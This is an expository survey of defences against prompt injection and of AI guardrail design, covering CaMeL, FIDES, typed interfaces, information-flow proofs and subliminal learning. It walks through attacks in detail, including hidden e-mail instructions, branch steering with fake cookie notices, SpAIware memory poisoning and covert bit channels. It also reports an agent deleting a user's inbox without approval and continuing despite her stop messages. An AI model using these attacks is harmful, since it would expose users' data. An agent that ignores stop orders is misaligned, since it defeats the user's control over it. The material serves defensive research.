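Ball and colleagues apply their results to the 2025 version of Scientist AI. In that version, one Scientist AI would suggest experiments and a more powerful one would judge whether they are safe. By the theorem about answers, even the more powerful one could miss some dangers. Similarly, a Scientist AI that screened prompts for an agent couldn't block every harmful one. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it checks, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. They also argue that sometimes the only way to find out whether an action is harmful is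 to carry it out.

Ball and colleagues accept that the theorems prove only that some models can evade filters, and that the models in the proofs are contrived. But they point out that flaws in computer security have seemed contrived before. In 2016, attackers used one such flaw to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

A better reply is that Scientist AI doesn't try to separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgement, which Ball and colleagues argue is impossible. In the 2026 design, the same predictor answers the user's question and estimates the harm of releasing the answer. The design instead keeps goals out of the predictor. If training succeeds, the predictor has no goal that hiding messages in its answers would serve, so no outside filter has to find them.

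This reply doesn't cover a Scientist AI that checks another company's agent, because the intelligence and the judgement are then in different systems again. This is the first use LawZero plans, and Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems it would check. However, the guardrail would check the actions the agent proposes, which may be easier to judge than its prompts. If a hidden instruction told an agent to delete a hospital's records, the filter might miss the instruction, but the guardrail would still be checking a request to delete the records. The theorem about answers matters only when the harm is hard to recognise, for example in a long business plan with a damaging effect that nobody has thought to look for.

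An honest predictor could also allow for messages it can't find. If it learned that one in 50 of an agent's reports contained a harmful message, but couldn't tell which, it could give every report a 2% chance of harm. The code would then have to allow all the reports or block them all. Blocking them all would be safe but would make the agent useless. Ball and colleagues rule out blocking everything by requiring a filter to let harmless prompts through. An honest predictor could also be wrong about some plans, and an agent that proposed enough plans might find one that the predictor wrongly rated as safe, much as a planner does when it maximises a learned value.

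Lu and Bengio would therefore not rely on the predictor alone. In their design, other software limits the agent's tools, permissions and network connections, and people approve important decisions. Some of these limits work even if nobody detects a hidden message. For example, an agent without permission to delete a hospital's records can't delete them, whatever instructions it has received.

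## A planner that never sees untrusted text

Removing permissions works only for tools an agent doesn't need. An assistant that answers its user's e-mail has to read messages from strangers and send replies. If a stranger's message contains an instruction to forward the user's private e-mail to another address, the assistant already has the tools to do it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone puts instructions in material that an AI reads so that the AI will follow them.

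In most agents, a language model receives the user's request and a list of tools, such as functions that read e-mail or send messages. When the model asks for a tool, ordinary code runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation before asking for the next tool. The attack works because the user's request and the stranger's message reach the model as one stream of text, and only the model's training helps it tell them apart. Filters and extra training make attacks harder but don't rule them out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites tests in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one.

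In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into a planner that chooses which tools to use and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planner never reads that text. It refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, such as "summary 1", and ordinary code fills in the answers when a tool needs them. A malicious e-mail can still take over the quarantined model, but that model can only give a wrong answer.

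### One task through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a complete system built around this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of program CaMeL runs. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3 pm, and Bob's e-mail address is somewhere in a team channel's messages.

1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a three-line program that reads the channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends Bob the message. It writes all three lines before anything has opened the channel.
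2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the messages with a tag that records where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which has to return an e-mail address. The address gets a tag showing that it came from the channel.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short piece of code that examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

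Someone might post an order in the channel to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only return an address, and the program has no line that deletes files.

A cleverer post could give the attacker's address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns that address, and the program sends the message to it. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the program is the one the user wanted and only a value in it is wrong. A policy could refuse any recipient whose address came from untrusted text, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, which has the same tag. The user would then have to confirm the address or give up on the task.

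CaMeL applies its policies to a tool call only when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of its possible steps and uses a tool called a model checker to search every path for violations. Under a rule that recipients must come from trusted sources, it would reject the program for Bob before running it. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring an agent to close every incident ticket it opens, which checks on single calls can't express. If a program fails, the planner receives the offending path and tries to repair the program. Because the map simplifies loops, the checker may also reject some safe programs.

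### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to plan in advance for everything the program might need. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one tool call at a time and sees some of the results. Whenever part of a result is less trusted than what the planner has already read, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see when three e-mails arrived, but only placeholders for their subjects and contents.

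If the user wants to send a colleague a summary of those e-mails, the planner calls the quarantined model to summarise the stored text. The summary goes into another variable, which the planner passes to the messaging tool. One of the e-mails could make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary, but it couldn't change who receives the summary.

FIDES uses fixed rules to combine labels. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a text that draws on both. A text that draws on a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. A policy can allow an important call only if the planner chose it using trusted text alone and everyone who will receive the information is allowed to read it.

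Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an e-mail contains a meeting request, the planner has to find out whether there is one. FIDES can have the quarantined model read the e-mail and show the planner only a yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planned attacks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against any of the planners, but the policies also blocked much legitimate work. When there was no attack, the ordinary planner completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the four settings without the policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model,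 FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

FIDES relies partly on its policies for protection, because its planner can choose to open a variable and read its contents. With the policies off, FIDES allowed 21 attacks. A stricter planner that could never open a variable allowed none, even without policies, but completed only about 46% of the tasks.

Many of the remaining failures are hard to avoid. In more than 40% of the banking and chat tasks, the right action depends on the text the agent finds. For example, a user may ask it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Untrusted text then has to determine the agent's actions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

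### What noninterference would require

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. In Dongol's version, the protected inputs are secrets. If inputs x and y differ only in their secrets, then

what the observer sees on x = what the observer sees on y

Designers can use the same equation to protect an agent from untrusted text. Here x and y differ only in that text, and the two sides of the equation are the parts of the agent's behaviour that people need to trust.

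CaMeL's planner meets this condition while it writes a program. Changing the messages in the channel can't change the program for Bob, because the planner has no access to them. The agent as a whole doesn't meet it, because the messages determine the address and, in a program with branches, which steps run. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secrets into public messages. An attacker may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. They consider full noninterference impractical because it would in effect ban any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

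Tracking information correctly is also difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first concerns a program that should not reveal whether a customer's balance is above some threshold. If the program sends an e-mail directly when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks it. But suppose it uses two extra variables, A and B, that both start as true:

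1. If the balance is above the threshold, set A to false.
2. If A is true, set B to false.
3. If B is true, send the e-mail.

If the balance is high, the first line sets A to false and CaMeL tags it as secret. The second line then does nothing, so B stays true with a public tag, and the third line sends the e-mail. If the balance is low, A stays true, B becomes false and no e-mail goes out. Anyone who receives the e-mail therefore knows that the balance is high. CaMeL doesn't detect this leak because it tags a variable only when the program changes it, and the program doesn't change B when the balance is high.

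The other leak is in the software around the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL lets the planner try again, and CaMeL's tags don't cover this retry loop. The result of an attempt, blocked or allowed, can reveal a yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. Sixteen such facts are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 65,535.

An honest planner has little reason to write programs like these. But CaMeL's planner may write any program that its restricted version of Python allows, so a proof that CaMeL is secure would have to cover them.

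### A proof that covers every program

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value, including the conversation with the language model, has a label. A program halts if a secret would determine whether it adds a message to a public conversation. This prevents leaks like the one through B, where the absence of a change reveals the secret.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the theorem compares probabilities. If two starting points differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, each visible result is equally likely from both, except for differences caused by runs that don't finish, including runs that a policy stops. Half the sum of these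 differences over all visible results is at most the average of the two starting points' shares of unfinished runs. For example, if 2% of runs don't finish from one starting point and 4% don't finish from the other, it is at most 3 percentage points.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem applies to the same interpreter that sends requests to the language model, so the system doesn't run a separate, unproved version. The theorem still relies on people to label their data correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. It also treats tools and data sources as parts of the program, which leaves out some of the ways real services behave.

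The language also lets a program endorse a value, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't expose secrets, whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies. But the proof doesn't rule out an endorsed value influencing a trusted action.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in this language that uses endorsement to complete tasks it otherwise could not. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 36 of 48 runs without an attack. CaMeL succeeded in 32 without its policies and 18 with them. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, too few to show that the agent is better than CaMeL without policies. With two other models, removing endorsement reduced the number of successful runs from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26.

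Across three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the payment whether or not the file had been tampered with.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol argues that noninterference rules out useful behaviour. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. What a stranger receives depends on her calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it does what she wants.

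Dongol proposes a standard called relative security, which compares the assistant with an imaginary one that runs the same program under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real assistant passes if, whenever an attacker can tell two possible secrets apart, some message to the imaginary assistant would also have let the attacker do so. If a hidden order makes the assistant send the calendar, that doesn't count as a leak, because a stranger could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. Sending Alice's password reset code would count, since no message would make the imaginary assistant send it.

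This standard can be too lenient. Suppose the imaginary assistant tells strangers whether a single guess at a four-digit code is right, and a hidden order makes the real assistant send the whole code. A stranger could already tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them to the imaginary assistant, so the real assistant meets the standard, even though it reveals in one message what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

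Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to test 25 small example agents. In one, a quarantined model reads Alice's private notes and a stranger's e-mail, then drafts a reply. Without tags, this agent can leak the notes, because the e-mail can make the quarantined model quote them. With tags like CaMeL's and a rule against sending private text, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the draft always counts as private because the model has read the notes, so the agent can never reply.

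Even a refusal can leak information. If the attacker can see the text of the refused reply, perhaps in an error log, the rule hasn't protected the notes. Showing only that the agent tried to send something would be harmless here. In another of Dongol's examples, the name of the refused tool is enough to leak information. A secret setting determines whether Alice's agent may use an internal tool. An injected instruction makes the agent try the tool, and an error message then reveals the setting.

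Information can also leak through a branch in the program. Suppose the program sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both digits are public, so the message passes the check on tags. If the stranger's e-mail makes the quarantined model base its answer on the notes, the digit reveals something about them. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap by also tagging values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol's analysis doesn't cover that mode.

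Asking Alice for approval helps only if she approves the exact message. If she approves only the use of the e-mail tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval to send her private data before her own reply goes out. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

Relative security applies only to leaks. An attack that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything is outside its scope.

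### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action. In CaMeL-NOVA, the extended version, the planner writes the whole program in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined model checks whether the description meets a condition, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.

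These programs are much longer than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, where tools have names and return tidy data:

| Average program | Lines | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 52 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CaMeL on computer use, without NOVA's planning instructions | 72 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| CaMeL-NOVA on computer use | 213 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in a computer-use program are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt.

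Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. CaMeL-NOVA had five attempts at each task, with a new program each time, and solved 62 at least once. With a single attempt, it solved 31, or 28%. A user could get the five-attempt result only with some way of telling which program would work.

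They also report an improvement of up to 19% for UI-TARS, a smaller open model, but this too depends on extra attempts. UI-TARS solved 60 of the benchmark's 339 gradable tasks without the defence. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 when it had three. The 19% also includes 30 ungraded tasks that count as solved by default.

CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because its planner replanned before every step and had to reread the whole history each time. The replanning did not clearly improve the results. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved by itself, the FIDES version solved 33% in one attempt and 67% in five, compared with 42% and 65% for CaMeL-NOVA.

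### Branch steering

An attacker can't add an action to a CaMeL program, which by itself stops many attacks. Garby and colleagues looked at 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a tool call that a program for the task would never normally include. But an attacker may still be able to influence which of the existing actions run. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker misleads the quarantined model about what is on the screen, so that the program takes the wrong one of its existing branches.

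For example, most programs that browse the web include a step for closing cookie notices. If an advertisement looks enough like a cookie notice, the vision model may classify it as one, and the program will click it and open the attacker's site. The planner never sees the advertisement, just as the purchasing program never saw supplier B's false complaints about its rival.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can refer to "send e-mail" because that action always means the same thing, but a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice or buy a product. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out and tested two other defences.

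One defence compared the vision model's report with the web page's code. It caught the false notice in one kind of advertisement but missed it in another, where the page's code also made the advertisement look like a cookie notice. The other defence had an independent model check the screenshot and the report. It couldn't reliably separate false notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate clicks. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels also got past it, even on a stricter setting that allowed many false alarms. This check raised the total token cost to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

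How much damage an attacker can do depends on what the program contains. One false report may be enough to misuse a routine step such as closing a notice. Redirecting a bank transfer would probably take several false reports, each fitting a particular point in the program. But Garby and colleagues found that when asked to follow the instructions in a file, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file could then choose almost any action.

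### Agents that hire other agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A coordinator takes requests from the user, a database agent looks up records, and a notification agent sends messages. The user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, but someone has hidden an instruction in the database to e-mail the data to an outside address.

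The database agent and the coordinator both handle the records correctly, and neither planner reads them. The coordinator's program then puts the summary into a request to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions, so its planner reads the hidden instruction and writes a program that also e-mails the data to the attacker. Each agent follows its own rules, but the untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when one agent passes it to another.

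Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. Their system, multi-CaMeL, keeps the tags on the data as it moves between agents, and the receiving planner can refer to the data but not read it. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it doesn't show how often an attack aimed at the handover would succeed. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

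An agent with a long-term memory can pass untrusted text to itself. Dongol analyses SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that a security researcher described in 2024. A web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory, and ChatGPT loaded that instruction into later conversations. The instruction made it display an image from a web address that contained the user's messages, so fetching the image sent those messages to the attacker.

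One possible defence is to take away risky tools once the agent reads untrusted text and restore them when a new conversation starts. Dongol shows that this fails if the system treats memory as trusted, because the new conversation restores the tools and then loads the attacker's instruction from memory. If loading the memory counts as reading untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure for any program and any number of conversations. The proof assumes that the attacker can't see the timing of the agent's actions and that the model eventually stops following injected instructions. With this rule, an agent that loads its memory at the start of every conversation couldn't fetch an image or save a new memory for the rest of that conversation.

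## An agent that reads reviews only as scores

A shopping agent should know what reviewers thought of a product before buying it, even though anyone can write a review. FIDES could let its planner see a yes or no from the quarantined model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds whole agents around such short answers. In these agents, the quarantined model may pass the acting model only integers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list that the designer has checked in advance. Free text stays in variables that the acting model can't read, as in FIDES.

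An answer can have several fields, and it can include a list if the designer sets a small limit on its length. Software can enforce the restriction even if the quarantined model doesn't follow its instructions. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes every response fit a given form, so a model can't return a category that the form doesn't allow. If the form has two number fields, the quarantined model can return only two numbers, whatever instructions a malicious review contains.

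### Three agents with and without the restriction

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary and a restricted version of each of three agents. The first shops in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, where each request describes the features and price the user wants. WebShop has no reviews, so they generated some with GPT-4o. In the restricted version, the quarantined model reads one review at a time and returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, along with the rest of the product page.

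For the attack, the researchers added a fake safety alert to one review, claiming that the product was a banned substance and ordering the agent to leave the page. They ran each of 500 requests five times and counted a result if it occurred in three of the five runs. The attack turned the ordinary agent away from 31.7% of the target products it chose without the attack.

The second agent arranges meetings by e-mail. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of suggested times, each chosen from fixed hourly slots. The acting model compares these with the user's calendar, and a separate model writes the reply. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's calendar for the week, including all event descriptions. The ordinary agent sent private descriptions in 63 of 100 conversations.

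The third agent fixes bugs in public software projects. An attacker had added a request to each bug report to create an unrelated file, and the ordinary agent obeyed in 98.9% of runs. The restricted version works in four steps:

1. The quarantined model reads the report and investigates the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix, and a list of suspicious regions. It identifies each region by a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug".
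2. A planner that has not read the report uses this answer to explore a clean copy of the code and write three plans.
3. A quarantined judge that has read the report returns the number of the best plan.
4. The acting model receives the plan and the list of regions, and writes the fix.

No attack succeeded against any of the restricted agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Successful attacks, ordinary | Successful attacks, restricted |
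|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Only the bug-fixing agent performed much worse. It fixed 81 of 180 bugs instead of 123, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to how much bug reports rely on ordinary language. A user might explain in a report that a program should leave out the year when two dates fall in the same year. The quarantined model can point to the right lines and choose "incorrect conditional logic", but the form has no field for the rule about years, so the acting model has to guess from the code what the program's users expected.

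The calendar agent needs little from an e-mail except the suggested times, which fit the form exactly. The shopping agent may have performed no worse because it didn't need the reviews. A purchase counts as a success if the product matches the requested features and price, and the researchers had added the reviews to a benchmark that worked without them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a shopper loses when scores replace reviews.

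The tests also omit some attacks. The shopping agent still reads product descriptions as text, so a seller could put an instruction there. The calendar test counted only leaks of private event descriptions, but the restricted agent still has to propose times when the user is free. Someone who kept rejecting its suggestions could learn much of the user's timetable.

### Measuring the interface in bits

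Noninterference would require that nothing in the reviews could affect the acting model. The restricted agents let a limited amount of information through, and a designer can calculate the limit. The usual measure, which *NIFuzz* (2025) applies to leaks in ordinary programs, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages that can pass. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 11 × 11 combinations, so each review carries at most

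log₂(121) ≈ 6.9 bits

Five reviews together carry up to 34.6 bits, but the acting model receives only the two medians. With an odd number of reviews, the medians again carry at most 6.9 bits. With an even number, a median can fall halfway between two scores, which allows 21 × 21 = 441 combinations, or 8.8 bits. A designer could try every combination on a product page and see what the agent does.

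That kind of testing is impossible for the bug-fixing agent. If a project has 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a single region carries up to 34 bits, and an answer with ten regions carries about 346, enough to encode a sentence of about 70 letters and spaces. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent attacks that hide text this way. For such an attack to work, the acting model would also have to decode the sentence and follow it.

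The range of each number matters as much as the length of the list. The general rule allows any integer, and a single 300-digit integer can carry nearly 1,000 bits. The shopping agent's interface is narrow because its designers also limited the scores to between 0 and 10.

*Trident* (2026) builds this measurement into an agent. Its planner queries sealed text, and the system counts the bits in each answer from the number of values it could have. For a caterer's e-mail, whether it contains an invoice counts as one bit, and which of three known vendors sent it counts as log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. The planner can write its own forms, but a monitor checks the ranges of possible answers and rejects requests for exact text.

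A limit in bits restricts how many different behaviours an attacker can choose between, but not how harmful those behaviours are. A single bit can cause a loss if it determines whether the agent pays an invoice. Branch steering succeeded with false answers of this size, and the prosecutor who misled the judge needed only two messages.

### False reviews

Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent manipulation through false information. A hostile reviewer can't give the shopping agent instructions but can still lower a product's score by lying about the product or telling the quarantined model to return 0.

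The median limits what a few such reviews can do. Suppose five honest reviews have support scores of 8, 8, 9, 7 and 9, and an attacker adds reviews that each score 0:

| Hostile reviews | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.7 |

One hostile review lowers the average by more than a point but leaves the median at 8. Once the attacker has written most of the reviews, the median falls to 0, below the average. A seller could use the same method to raise a bad product's median to 10. The acting model can get some warning from the number of reviews, since a single hostile 0 lowers the median to 4 when the only other review is an honest 8.

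This protection depends on the quarantined model reading each review separately. If it read them all together, an instruction in one review could change the scores of the others, and the median would no longer offer protection. The relevance score helps less than it might because the agent calculates the two medians independently, so a review that scores 0 for relevance still counts fully towards the product's support.

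### Whether numbers are always harmless

Training a model on numbers can change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They train a "student" model on only the numbers from the teacher's answers. In some cases, the student then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

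The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same background instructions as in training, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without those instructions, it did so in about 13%. They found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of numbers added to the model, and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

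Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect without LoRA in Pythia, a small model. It was strongest when teacher and student began as the same model. In that case, 97% of students came to prefer the animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group, and their typical increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and their original training data was in a different order, only 19% of students did so, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

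A developer couldn't reliably remove the trait by looking for patterns in the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5–36% in another family of models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the transfer to rare points where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens.

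In all these experiments, training on thousands of examples changed the student's weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model responds. Reading a median score of 8 doesn't change the shopping agent's weights, and the agent doesn't keep the score after the task ends. The risk would return if a company kept records of such scores and later trained the acting model on them, especially if the same model had produced the scores.

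Numbers can also affect a model that is only reading them. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, and the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. They suggest the cause is that a model has far more words and numbers in its vocabulary than independent directions to represent them, so some unrelated ones overlap, and making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

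Such links are not consistent across models. Velmurugan's *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) tested whether animals that made a number more likely also became more likely when the model read that number. The average correlation was only 0.11 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.08 in one with 70 billion. Two small Qwen models showed no positive link.

Both studies also told the model to love the number, an instruction that the restricted interface would block. An attacker who wrote reviews for the shopping agent could influence only a few small numbers in labelled fields. The bug-fixing agent accepts a much wider range of numbers, so an attacker would have more to choose from but still couldn't tell the model how to feel about them.

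### An instruction lost in a summary

A narrow interface can also remove instructions that the agent needs. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task runs long, many agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. If an instruction appeared only in that conversation and the summary omits it, the agent can no longer see it.

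In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her original instruction. She sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

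In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a different model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted e-mails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it could read it.

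Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. Wang and colleagues explain that the software and models that write summaries focus on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. A summary can therefore omit a rule about how to do the work and still look complete.

More capable models also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth. In real conversations with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Task scores often don't reveal the loss, because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed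 only in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues solve this by keeping the constraints separate from the summary. A small model reads each of the user's messages and copies any lasting constraint into a list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints. When models had to choose between an action that obeyed a constraint and one that broke it, they chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and at least 93% of the time with the list attached. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, a stranger's e-mail can't add a constraint to the list unless the user copies the e-mail into a message.

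## Trained networks in which knowing and choosing are not separate

The shopping agent contained two models, so its designers could limit what one passed to the other. Many agents are instead a single network that takes in a goal and a record of events and outputs an action. No part of the network is labelled as a world model, so a designer who wants to hide a fact has no interface to restrict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned what its actions bring about, and not only what to do in each situation. Such a network can therefore still contain knowledge that a designer would want to hide from its decisions.

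### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states. The agent sees which state it is in, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also include alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

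Two numbers describe how competent the agent is, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem's only assumption about how the agent works inside is that it doesn't choose at random.

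Let p be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices are enough to calculate an estimate p̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

for any n above 1. If p is 0.3, the failure rate is 10% and the depth is 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. At a depth of 10,001, it is within 0.007. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% reveals p to within about 0.02 at that depth.

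The proof works by giving the agent pairs of bets. For example, a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. It makes ten pushes in all, returning to its starting place after each one. It meets its goal if it turns on a red lamp first and the door then opens at most k times, or if it turns on a green lamp first and the door then opens more than k times. The robot pushes the door in the same way whichever lamp it chooses, so the lamp shows only which result it is betting on.

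| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect agent switches from green to red when k reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 50% may pick the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. With more pushes, this uncertainty shrinks as a share of the total. Each push adds two steps to the goal, so the estimate improves with depth.

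The theorem shows that anyone who can watch the agent choose between enough goals could calculate a world model from its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. The agent may also be ignorant of rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, the theorem allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, which is more than the probability itself.

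The theorem implies that if designers use epistemic exclusion to keep information about a common consequence of an action out of a network, the network will do badly at some goals that depend on that consequence.

### Agents that act at random or can't see where they are

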